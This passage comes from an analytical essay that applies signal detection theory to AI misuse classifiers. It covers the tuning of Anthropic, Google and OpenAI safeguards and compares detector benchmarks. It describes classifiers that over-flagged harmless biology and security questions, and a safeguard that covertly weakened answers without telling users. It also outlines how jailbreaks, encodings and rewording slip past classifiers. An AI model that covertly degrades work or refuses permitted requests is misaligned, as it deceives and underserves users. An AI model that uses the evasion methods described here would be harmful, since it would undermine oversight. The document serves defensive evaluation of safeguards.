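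d' = √[(d₁² + d₂² − 2ρd₁d₂) / (1 − ρ²)]

For two equally good classifiers, this simplifies to d₁ × √(2/(1 + ρ)). The table applies it to the same pair.

| Correlation between errors | Combined d' | Hit rate at 0.1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.24 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 3.87 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 3.46 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 3.16 | 53% |
| 1 | 3.00 | 46% |

Adding a weaker classifier may not improve detection. If one classifier has a d' of 3 and the other a d' of 2, the pair reaches 3.61 when their errors are independent. When the correlation between their errors is 2/3, the best combination ignores the weaker classifier, and averaging the two scores equally would lower d' from 3 to 2.74.

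These formulas fit what Cunningham and colleagues observed. On red-team exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with an external classifier helped a great deal, while combining two external classifiers helped only modestly. The probe and the external classifiers were trained on similar data, but the external classifiers are separate models that process the text, while the probe uses the activity inside the model that is answering. Two language models trained the same way to classify the same text seem more likely to make the same mistakes than a language model and a probe.

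The published correlations can't go directly into the formula. They compare rankings, and the attempts they cover may vary in how harmful they were. Such variation makes any two competent classifiers agree more. Attackers may also search for requests that both classifiers score low, so a correlation measured on old attacks may understate how often both classifiers will miss the same attack in future.

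The rule for combining two classifiers also affects how many harmful exchanges they catch. Suppose the same pair, each with a d' of 3 and independent errors, is limited to 0.1% false alarms in total. If either classifier can block an exchange on its own, as in the system with separate request and answer classifiers, the pair catches 62% of harmful exchanges. If both must flag it, as in a simple cascade, the best equal thresholds catch 76%. Adding the scores catches 88%, because two scores that are each slightly too low for a flag can add up to enough for one.

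Adding the two classifiers' scores only for exchanges that the first one escalates loses a little of this gain. If the first classifier escalates the highest-scoring 5.5% of harmless traffic, the hit rate falls from 88% to about 84%, and false alarms also fall slightly. In return, the second classifier does not have to run on the other 94.5% of harmless traffic.

### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind combined a probe and a language model in a similar way. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research on requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes Google now uses in Gemini. The probes in this research read only the request.

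Very long requests caused the most trouble. In the tests, harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly code, and harmful ones combined the code with a short malicious request. A probe scores each position in the text, then combines the scores into one verdict. If it averages them, the harmless text dilutes the harmful part. If it relies on the highest scores, every additional passage adds another chance of a false alarm. With 1,000 independent passages and a false-alarm rate of 0.01% for each, almost 10% of harmless requests would trigger a false alarm.

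The researchers chose a design they call "rolling", which averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest average. The table compares the designs on long requests and includes a general-purpose Gemini model instructed to act as a classifier.

| Classifier | Harmless long requests flagged | Harmful long requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Probe, average of all positions | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Probe, highest positions | 44.0% | 0% |
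| Probe, rolling windows | 1.2% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0.7% | 6.1% |

The first two designs failed for different reasons. On these requests, the averaging probe has a d' of about 0.2, so no threshold could give it low rates of both misses and false alarms. The probe that relies on the highest positions has a d' of about 3 after the log-linear correction, and it failed partly because the researchers had set its threshold on short requests. The rolling design is more sensitive than either, with a d' of about 4.1. Training an older design directly on long requests worked about as well, but the training cost 22 times as much.

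Kramár and colleagues set thresholds by minimizing a weighted sum of the two error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic and 5 for misses. Under the cost rule, this gives a β of 10, as in the earlier worked example. They also gave false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2, but used it only to score the finished classifiers.

The cascade uses two thresholds: it passes requests that the probe scores very low, flags those it scores very high, and sends the rest to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a final decision. When the probe sent about 8% of requests to Flash, the weighted error was lower than for the probe or Flash alone, at around one-fiftieth of the cost of using Flash on everything. The uncertainty is large, though, and most of the confidence intervals overlap. Anthropic's final system also escalates the most suspicious exchanges and keeps the probe's score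 as part of the decision.

None of these methods withstood adaptive attacks well. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had disguised, and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

### OpenAI's tiers

In 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks with software tools. Its system card, the safety report a developer publishes with a model, describes a two-tier system that monitors all of the product's traffic for biological and chemical risks. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of the equivalent system for GPT-5, in which the first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether the content relates to biology.

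A topic filter saves money because most conversations have nothing to do with biology. But it does little to distinguish a vaccine researcher from someone building a weapon, since both are discussing biology, so the second tier has to do that alone. This is difficult. For example, OpenAI's "High Risk Dual Use Biology" category covers substantial help with designing or modifying a self-replicating biological agent, and the company acknowledges that this may include work on vaccines and medicines. Anthropic's first stage looks for attempted misuse instead, so its score can also contribute to the final decision.

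OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and also refuses fewer harmless ones. OpenAI calls this a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one type of error falls and neither rises. On an ROC plot, this moves the model to a better curve. However, the tests used deliberately difficult requests and measured the model's own behaviour, without the classifiers around it. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more readily for users flagged as potentially high risk, which shifts the criterion for them.

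### Who still gets flagged

A classifier can have a low refusal rate overall but a much higher one for people whose work resembles misuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* also tested the chemical-weapons classifiers on three sets of chemistry questions. The classifiers flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, which are much harder. On 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% the main model had already refused. That increase is about nine times the 0.38-point increase on general traffic.

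If the scores follow bell curves of equal spread, the gap between 1.50% and 26.05% means GPQA questions score about 1.5 standard deviations higher on average than MMLU questions, much like the toxicologists' exchanges in the earlier example.

When robustness was fixed at 20%, larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions. The researchers concluded that the smaller ones probably lacked the knowledge to tell advanced chemistry from dangerous chemistry. This supports the idea that such false alarms are partly avoidable. But a real system has to catch far more than 20% of attacks. That requires a lower threshold, which may make it harder to avoid flagging harmless advanced questions.

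Google's cybersecurity results show the same unevenness. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a classifier, flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding requests but 14.1% of harmless security questions. The selected probe flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively. The probe therefore flagged harmless security questions about half as often as the much larger model, and both missed 8.6% of short, undisguised attacks.

Anthropic's own probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, and it now contributes slightly more than half of the final score. Scientists make up a small part of all traffic, so refusals could become more common for them even while the overall refusal rate falls.

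## What happened when Claude Fable 5's thresholds met real users?

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that it expected to flag many harmless requests. Flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry went to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic said it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so that it could release the model safely and quickly, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Over the next three months it announced four changes to these safeguards, the last with a new version, Fable 5.1. It tended to give a figure for one kind of error and a general assurance about the other, which makes it hard to tell whether a change moved the threshold, improved sensitivity or altered what counts as harmful.

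Anthropic was cautious because of the model's abilities. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of trusted partners. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled security experts.

### A deliberately wide margin

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published three weeks after the launch, describes a "safety margin". The company sets its cybersecurity classifiers to flag some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In signal detection terms, Anthropic lowered the criterion, which makes more sense when a flag leads only to fallback.

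Anthropic also argues that the margin limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. In a hypothetical example, a clearly harmful request scores 5, a borderline one scores 3, and a jailbreak lowers any score by 2.5. The jailbreak gets both requests through if the threshold is 2.8, but only the borderline one if the threshold is 1. A jailbreak that made a harmful request look entirely innocent would still get past either threshold.

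Anthropic also broadened its definition of what to block in biology. Its earlier models blocked a narrow set of requests related to biological weapons. Anthropic was no longer certain this was enough, because well-resourced groups might seek help with dangerous research and models had become better at real scientific tasks. It therefore sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. Under that rule, flagging a pupil's question about cells is a correct detection, although it would be a false alarm if the classifier's target were harm rather than biology in general.

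Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) contains good evidence that Fable 5's new cybersecurity classifiers stop more attacks than the old ones. In one test, an automated attacker tried to get each model to carry out short hacking tasks, going back or starting again whenever a classifier blocked it. It completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards, and 5% on Fable 5. In ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

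A lower threshold and better scores could each explain these results. To separate their effects, we would need to compare how often the old and new classifiers flag the same set of harmless coding sessions, including some as long as those in ExploitBench. Anthropic probably changed both the threshold and the scores, since it trained new classifiers and widened the margin.

### What users ran into

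Some flags looked absurd. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported that when Fable 5 was asked "What is protein?" the day after launch, the system switched to a weaker model. The same question soon got a normal answer. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* also reported refusals of harmless requests.

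A tester who publishes as seconds0 ran a more systematic test, using 120 multiple-choice questions from the academic test MMLU. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With so few questions per subject, the gap between high-school biology and virology could be due to chance. Still, a classifier that scored questions for harm should have blocked virology much more often than high-school biology. The results fit Anthropic's broad rule about biology better than they fit a low threshold on a harm score.

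Anthropic's test of excessive refusal did not show this. According to the system card, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects with no system prompt, and 0.49% with the Claude app's system prompt, the same as Opus 4.8. But Anthropic ran these tests with fallback active and counted only requests that the model declined to engage with, so a flagged question that Opus 4.8 answered presumably did not count as a refusal.

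The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users, and it counts sessions, not requests. If one session in 25 touched on biology, the classifiers could have interrupted all of those sessions and the average would still have been 4%.

*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the classifiers also kept several independent organizations from fully evaluating Fable 5, because it refused some test prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some evaluators also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic now kept all traffic for 30 days, a rule it had introduced partly to help find and reduce false alarms.

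### The safeguard that users could not see

Another safeguard covered requests for help with developing frontier language models, such as building the infrastructure to train them. Anthropic was concerned that Fable 5 would speed up other developers who might not have comparable safeguards. At launch, this safeguard made Fable 5 less effective without notifying the user or switching to another model. The original system card, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), listed modifying the prompt and steering the model's internal activations as possible methods. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

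*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that researchers objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the policy "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage" and thought it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the restriction would hamper people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

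Anthropic reversed the policy the day after launch and apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff". Requests flagged by this safeguard would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. In a statement that Willison reproduces, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, whereas an invisible one can target requests more narrowly and raise very few false alarms. A spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false alarms while the company refined its classifiers.

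Signal detection theory supports this reasoning, because a visible flag helps attackers reword their requests. If all of the 0.03% were false alarms, the threshold would be 3.43 standard deviations above the harmless average. If this rewording lowered harmful scores by one standard deviation, Anthropic would have to lower the threshold by the same amount to keep its hit rate. The false-alarm rate would then rise to 0.75%, 25 times as high.

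However, each hidden false alarm does more damage than a visible one. A researcher who receives a secretly weakened answer may conclude that the research idea was bad, when a notice would have let them complain or use another model. Users also can't report false alarms they don't know about, so Anthropic would have had more trouble finding its mistakes, and outsiders could not have checked that they were rare.

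The switch to visible fallback changed the consequence of a flag. It is harder to tell whether Anthropic also lowered the threshold, because the revised system card drops the 0.03% estimate and doesn't give the share of traffic that the visible version flags. It says only that the classifiers should not affect "the vast majority of AI development or research". Willison welcomed the reversal but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category. He objects to the definition of harm, so a more accurate classifier would not resolve his objection.

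### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said the order required the company to restrict access for foreign nationals, including those inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic considers this a minor bypass. Its tests found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. In Anthropic's view, the classifiers had let through a request from the safety margin, and the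 technique gave access only to routine defensive work. The government's response suggests that it initially saw the bypass as much more serious.

Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. An ordinary hit rate counts all misses equally, so a severity scale would add useful information about how serious each miss is.

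The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a newly trained classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Lowering a classifier's threshold likewise increases both hits and false alarms.

A lower threshold is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. Suppose the old classifier flagged 10% of requests that used the technique and 1% of routine coding requests. Lowering the threshold enough to flag 99% of requests that used the technique would also flag 90% of routine coding requests, which would make the model useless for coding. Unless the old classifier already caught most uses of the technique, the new training must have made the classifier more sensitive to it.

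Anthropic trained the new classifier to catch this technique, so the 99% figure shows little about how well it would catch others. It would be more useful to compare the old and new classifiers' hit rates on bypasses that neither saw in training, and their false-alarm rates on the same coding requests. Anthropic adds that researchers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Department of Commerce, tested both sets of safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", which is reassuring but doesn't replace the hit and false-alarm rates.

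### Fewer biology fallbacks

On 7 August, Anthropic announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its testing. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked a range of experts for comments, made new training data and retrained the classifier. Users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, laboratory results or biology they are studying. Virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger fallbacks, now to Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists therefore cannot yet use Fable 5 for research or drug development.

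Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content (useful for both good and harm), but it gives no hit rate, which matters a great deal here. Anthropic says it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so the original classifier might have flagged, for example, 90% of harmless biology requests and 99.9% of harmful ones. Because misuse is rare, an 85% cut in fallbacks would then lower the false-alarm rate to about 13.5%. The table shows two ways to reach that rate, assuming bell curves of equal spread.

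| | False-alarm rate | Hit rate | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch (invented rates) | 90% | 99.9% | 1.81 |
| After moving only the threshold | 13.5% | 76% | 1.81 |
| After improving the scores, with the same hit rate | 13.5% | 99.9% | 4.19 |

The classifier misses almost a quarter of harmful requests in the second row and one in a thousand in the third. We can't tell from the phrase "still generally trigger" where between them the real classifier lies. Anthropic describes both kinds of change, saying that the boundary moved to let more requests through and that the classifier became better at telling harmless queries from dual-use ones.

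The definition also changed, and the new constitution explicitly permits many ordinary health questions that fell under the broad rule at launch. Removing a whole subject from the forbidden category can cut fallbacks sharply without making the classifier any better at recognizing misuse. The retraining probably improved the scores somewhat too, because detailed descriptions of harmless content had helped Anthropic's earlier classifiers. Comparing the old and new versions' hit rates on the same set of harmful requests would show how much of the reduction in fallbacks came at the expense of detection.

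In August, Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks across its products. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applied it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower category that leaves out most of what a working biologist would ask.

### Opus 5 and Fable 5.1

By the time of the August update, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* explains that Opus 5's cybersecurity check, like Fable 5's, pairs a probe with a second model. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Claude Opus 5* reports Anthropic's claim that the classifiers trigger 85% less often, apparently compared with Fable 5's. On the FrontierBench benchmark, the safety classifiers' trigger rate fell from 42% to 5%, while measures of resistance to attack changed little.

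If those measures are comparable, the results point to a real gain in sensitivity, because false alarms seem to have fallen without a matching rise in misses. This is the strongest sign of such a gain in the sequence. But Anthropic may also have allowed Opus 5 to do more because it is less dangerous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* says that the model remains behind Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tasks. Testing both classifiers on the same model, with the same harmless requests and attacks, would show whether sensitivity improved.

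Mowshowitz asks why Anthropic could not apply the improvement to Fable. The system card for Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, partly explains why. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for that model because it is better at hacking, a choice the cost rule supports. The model's classifiers are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5.

Fable 5.1 nevertheless interrupts people less than Fable 5 did. Anthropic says that users of Claude Code, its programming tool, can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Part of the reduction comes from a change in what the safeguards are meant to block. Fable 5.1 is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, though still not to write exploits for them. By September, any user could therefore get much of what the Amazon researchers had needed a bypass to get in June.

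The size of this effect is unknown. If 35 of every 100 earlier interventions concerned searches for vulnerabilities, and none of those requests now triggers a flag, then a drop in the total from 100 to 40 means a drop from 65 to 40, or 38%, on all other requests. Even that drop could come from a higher threshold, better scores or both, and one would again need the hit rate on a fixed set of attacks to tell which.

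The baseline is also unclear, because Anthropic compares the new safeguards with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If those were the safeguards from the July return, part of the 60% may only undo the extra false alarms that Anthropic introduced then. Users were still better off overall, because the system card reports fewer false alarms than at Fable 5's original launch.

Anthropic's announcement describes the 60% as a reduction in "false positives" and elsewhere as a reduction in interventions. The Fable 5.1 system card defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". By that definition, harmless requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks as part of the safety margin are not false positives, though they are still false alarms to the user.

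### The case for releasing early

Anthropic defends the wide margin by saying that holding Fable 5 back until the safeguards were much better would have delayed general access by weeks or months. During that delay, Opus 4.8 would have been the best generally available Claude model, so a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 lost little compared with a later release. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback.

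Some commentators were sympathetic. Understanding AI found Anthropic's caution understandable because, without its safeguards, Fable 5 has the same hacking abilities as Mythos. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, called Fable 5 a "super exciting release" but said its safeguards were "a little too trigger-happy for launch", and hoped Anthropic would tune them over time. He had joined Anthropic the month before, so he was not a neutral observer.

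The comparison with a delay is less convincing for businesses that built products on Fable 5. When software calls the model directly, a flagged request gets a refusal instead of an answer from Opus 4.8, unless the developer has set up a fallback. In Anthropic's tests on AutomationBench, which measures performance on business workflows, Fable 5 scored zero on the tasks where its safeguards intervened. An unpredictable refusal in the middle of a long job can be worse for a business than using a weaker model throughout.

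Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. If the people who trigger the most flags leave or stop asking certain questions, the fallback rate in live traffic falls even if the classifier doesn't change.

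The wide margin was a reasonable way to release a dangerous model early, provided that users could see when it affected them and Anthropic narrowed it quickly. Users could see when fallback occurred, but not when the hidden safeguard affected them. As for speed, everyday users waited about two months for the biology update, and in September professional biologists were still waiting for the access programme to open beyond its first few participants.

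## Which published figures allow two classifiers to be compared?

Anthropic published the share of sessions flagged by Fable 5's classifiers, the percentage reduction in fallbacks, and the hit rate on one bypass technique. Other developers and researchers publish accuracy, F1, AUC or precision. Few of these figures can be compared with one another, and some change when the same classifier is evaluated on a different test.

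### Figures that depend on the test set

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of harmful exchanges and flags 1% of harmless ones. Its F1 score combines precision and hit rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate / (precision + hit rate)

The table shows accuracy, precision and F1 for this one classifier on tests with different shares of harmful exchanges.

| Share of test exchanges that are harmful | Accuracy | Precision | F1 |
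|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94.5% | 98.9% | 0.94 |
| 10% | 98.1% | 90.9% | 0.90 |
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 0.62 |
| 0.1% | 99.0% | 8.3% | 0.15 |
| 0.001% | 99.0% | 0.09% | 0.002 |

As misuse becomes rarer, accuracy rises towards 99%, because nearly all exchanges are harmless and the classifier passes 99% of those. Precision falls towards zero because almost all flags are false alarms, and F1 falls with it.

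Researchers usually make a large share of test items harmful, because a realistic mix would need millions of exchanges to include enough misuse. Published precision and F1 scores therefore tend to correspond to the top rows of this table and do not carry over to real traffic.

Rankings by F1 can also reverse when the mix of harmful and harmless items changes. On a balanced test, classifier A from the earlier comparison has an F1 of 0.90, and classifier B, which flags more readily, has 0.86. Akinrele and Gowda tested their prompt-injection detectors on several sets, one of which had 109 attacks among 149 prompts. With that mix, B would score higher than A, 0.94 to 0.93. Akinrele and Gowda report macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful items and the F1 for harmless ones. It gives both classes equal weight but still depends on the mix.

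A reader who knows the share of harmful items in the test can undo the problem for precision. If π is that share, then

FA = H × [π / (1 − π)] × [(1 − precision) / precision]

### A high AUC and no hits

OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* describes a detector that checks an AI agent's actions against what the user asked for. If the user asks about the weather in Tokyo and the agent tries to wire money, the detector should flag the transfer. A language model makes this check and returns a confidence between 0 and 1. OpenAI tested six models in this role on 1,000 synthetic conversations, half of which contained an action that should be flagged.

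Unlike F1, the AUC does not depend on the share of harmful items. If the equal-spread model held, the AUC would also determine the hit rate at any false-alarm rate. The next table compares the hit rates predicted this way with the published hit rates for four of the models.

| Model | AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, predicted from AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms, published |
|---|---|---|---|
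| gpt-5 | 0.9997 | 99% | 99.8% |
| gpt-5-nano | 0.9987 | 97% | 99.6% |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.9930 | 87% | 98.6% |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 0.9431 | 46% | 0.0% |

The prediction is too low for gpt-4.1-mini and far too high for gpt-4.1-nano, which catches nothing when false alarms are limited to 1%, or five of the 500 harmless conversations. OpenAI also reports that gpt-4.1-nano reaches a precision of 98.2% at a hit rate of 80%. By the formula above, that corresponds to a false-alarm rate of about 1.5%, or seven or eight harmless conversations. Allowing two or three more false alarms therefore raises the hit rate from zero to at least 80%.

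Coarse scores are the most likely cause. Suppose gpt-4.1-nano gives its highest score to just over 400 of the harmful conversations and to seven or eight of the harmless ones. Every threshold then flags either the whole group or none of it, and flagging the whole group exceeds the 1% limit. The other published figures fit this explanation. They imply false-alarm rates of about 17% at a 90% hit rate and 42% at 95%, and an ROC curve that joins these points with straight lines has an area of about 0.935, close to the published 0.9431.

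Chegini and colleagues saw the same effect when they compared the probability that the model QwQ-32B assigned to the word "unsafe" with the confidence it stated when asked for a number from 0 to 100. At 1% false alarms on XSTest, without written reasoning, the probability caught 94.9% of unsafe items and the stated confidence caught none. The stated confidence also caught none on four of the other eight data sets, although the two scores ranked items similarly on average. Chegini and colleagues think the stated numbers take too few distinct values to allow a precise threshold.

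The zero for gpt-4.1-nano could also have occurred because six harmless conversations, perhaps mislabelled, scored higher than every harmful one. But more than 400 harmful conversations would then have to score between the sixth harmless conversation and the eighth or ninth, which seems unlikely without ties.

A detector with a zero of this kind may still be useful. If the developer flagged a random two thirds of the tied conversations, the hit rate would be about 55% at 1% false alarms. At 1.5% false alarms, the hit rate is 80% or more. But 1.5% is high for a detector that runs on mostly harmless traffic. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, precision would fall from 98.2% to about 5%.

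### Rankings under a strict limit

The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the most useful single figure for a classifier that must rarely interrupt legitimate users. Two studies from 2026 show how often it gives a different result from the usual averages.

Akinrele and Gowda trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on three collections of new prompts. The first mixed harmful requests from HarmBench with ordinary instructions. The second mixed prompt injections with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore" or "system". The third was a larger, standard collection of injections. For each collection, the table shows the detector with the best macro-F1 and another that did better at a false-alarm rate of 1%. RoBERTa and DeBERTa are fairly small language models, trained here as classifiers. The "rules" check for signs such as an attempt to override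 earlier instructions.

| Test | Detector | Macro-F1 | AUC | Hit rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | DeBERTa | 0.753 | 0.854 | 34% |
| | RoBERTa plus rules | 0.749 | 0.867 | 46% |
| Injections and suspicious wording | Word frequencies | 0.808 | 0.923 | 23% |
| | DeBERTa | 0.731 | 0.878 | 35% |
| Standard injections | Text similarity plus rules | 0.730 | 0.803 | 6% |
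| | RoBERTa plus rules | 0.637 | 0.812 | 12% |

In all three tests, a developer who chose by macro-F1 would have picked a detector that catches fewer attacks under the strict limit. In the second test, choosing by AUC would have had the same result. DeBERTa's 35% in that test is an average over three training runs that differed widely, so its lead over the word-frequency detector is uncertain.

Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a publicly available detector. On the standard injections, it had the highest hit rate of the detectors compared at 1% false alarms. On the test with suspicious wording, it caught none of the attacks at 1% false alarms and 0.3% of them at 5%. Because allowing more false alarms barely raised its hit rate, the cause is probably different from that for gpt-4.1-nano. Many harmless prompts seem to have scored higher than nearly all the attacks.

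The researchers suspect, but did not test, that poor calibration explains much of the weakness at strict limits. But calibration cannot explain hit rates read off an ROC curve, because the usual recalibration methods don't change the order of the scores. The detectors must have ranked some harmless prompts above many of the attacks.

Chegini and colleagues found that letting their Llama model write out its reasoning raised its accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% but cut its hit rate at 1% false alarms by almost two thirds. On XSTest, the reasoning version caught 97.4% of unsafe items and flagged 17.9% of safe ones at the default threshold, but it caught no unsafe items at 1% false alarms.

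They also told models to answer "unsafe" only if they were at least 90% certain. On a data set called ToxicChat, this instruction raised QwQ-32B's hit rate at 1% false alarms from 21.5% to 40.1% when the model reasoned first. Although the instruction sounds like a request to raise the criterion, a change of criterion alone could not have caused this increase, because the false-alarm rate was the same in both cases.

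The hit rate at a fixed false-alarm rate describes only one point on the curve, so it doesn't show what a developer with a looser limit would get. Even a 1% limit is ten times the one Anthropic's researchers set. The hit rate also depends on the harmless items used, because a 1% false-alarm rate is much harder to meet on prompts full of suspicious words than on ordinary traffic. Both studies set their thresholds using the test results themselves, so their figures leave out the drift that can occur when a threshold fixed in advance is put into use.

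### An independent comparison

Companies that sell or publish misuse detectors mostly test them on their own data. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) instead built a common test, BELLS, and ran five specialised detectors and six general language models on it. They gave each general model a short instruction to output 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 otherwise.

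BELLS has 990 plain requests, split equally among harmless, borderline and harmful. The harmful requests cover 11 categories with 30 requests each. BELLS also has more than 5,000 disguised versions, which use encodings such as Base64, fictional or role-play framings, or jailbreaks written by another model.

The next table covers six of the 11 systems. The two hit-rate columns in the paper's main results seem to be swapped, because the figures under "adversarial" match the paper's separate category results for plain requests. The next table switches them back, which does not affect the scores.

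| System | Type | Plain harmful requests flagged | Disguised harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged | BELLS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | General | 86.6% | 86.8% | 1.5% | 0.926 |
| Grok 2 | General | 84.0% | 89.0% | 7.2% | 0.896 |
| DeepSeek V3 | General | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.7% | 0.839 |
| NeMo | Specialised | 86.2% | 79.5% | 18.9% | 0.820 |
| Lakera | Specialised | 66.5% | 77.8% | 10.1% | 0.810 |
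| LLM Guard | Specialised | 0.2% | 79.9% | 0.0% | 0.700 |

All six general models scored higher than all five specialised detectors. The comparison between GPT-4 and NeMo is especially clear because they caught the same share of plain harmful requests, but NeMo flagged more than 12 times as many harmless ones. NeMo is itself built on an older general model, GPT-3.5, with a more elaborate prompt. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that general ability matters more than specialised training for detecting misuse.

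The BELLS score is harder to interpret than the rates behind it. It is a weighted average of the two hit rates (a quarter each) and the share of harmless requests that pass (half). A system that flags nothing and one that flags everything therefore both score 0.50, though the paper gives 0.66 for the second, which does not follow from its formula. LLM Guard scores 0.70 although it misses almost every plain harmful request.

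The weights also imply how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. Misses and false alarms count equally as *rates*, so when 1 exchange in 100,000 is harmful, one miss counts as much as about 100,000 false alarms. DeepSeek V3 and NeMo have similar scores, but if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful and plainly worded, about 10% of DeepSeek's flags would be correct, compared with 0.5% of NeMo's.

BELLS compares each system at a single operating point. The general models answered only 0 or 1, so nobody can tell from the results what NeMo would catch at GPT-4's false-alarm rate. DeepSeek's 0.7% false-alarm rate is about two of the 330 harmless requests. GPT-4 also did the first round of labelling, which Mariaccia and colleagues acknowledge may have helped it slightly.

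Some low hit rates probably reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful. All six general models flagged every request about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but only 3% to 30% of the "expert advice" requests. The results are from early 2025 and do not cover the classifiers that Anthropic and other large developers run internally, which outsiders could not test. Anthropic's classifiers are trained language models, so the finding that some small specialised detectors do badly may not apply to them.

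### What the rate is a share of

Developers who report on live traffic usually publish a flag rate, which mixes hits and false alarms:

flag rate = π × H + (1 − π) × FA

The flag rate is close to the false-alarm rate only if true misuse makes up a small part of what the classifier flags, and rare misuse alone doesn't guarantee this. Anthropic's system with a probe and an external classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic. Suppose 1 exchange in 2,000 were harmful and the system caught 90% of them. Hits would then be 0.045% of traffic, and the false-alarm rate would be only about 0.005%, a tenth of the published flag rate. If misuse were 100 times rarer, the two rates would be nearly equal.

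The unit matters as much. Anthropic gave Fable 5's flag rate as a share of sessions, and a session can contain many requests. If every session held 20 requests and each had the same independent chance of a flag, 5% of sessions flagged would mean about 0.26% of requests:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^(1/20) = 0.0026

Flags are unlikely to be independent, because a person who asks one question about virology will probably ask more. If every request in the affected sessions triggered a flag, the rate per request would also be 5%. A 5% rate per session could therefore mean that anywhere from 0.25% to 5% of requests are flagged. The rate per person is different again. With a 5% chance per session, about 79% of people would get at least one flag in 30 sessions if the flags fell at random.

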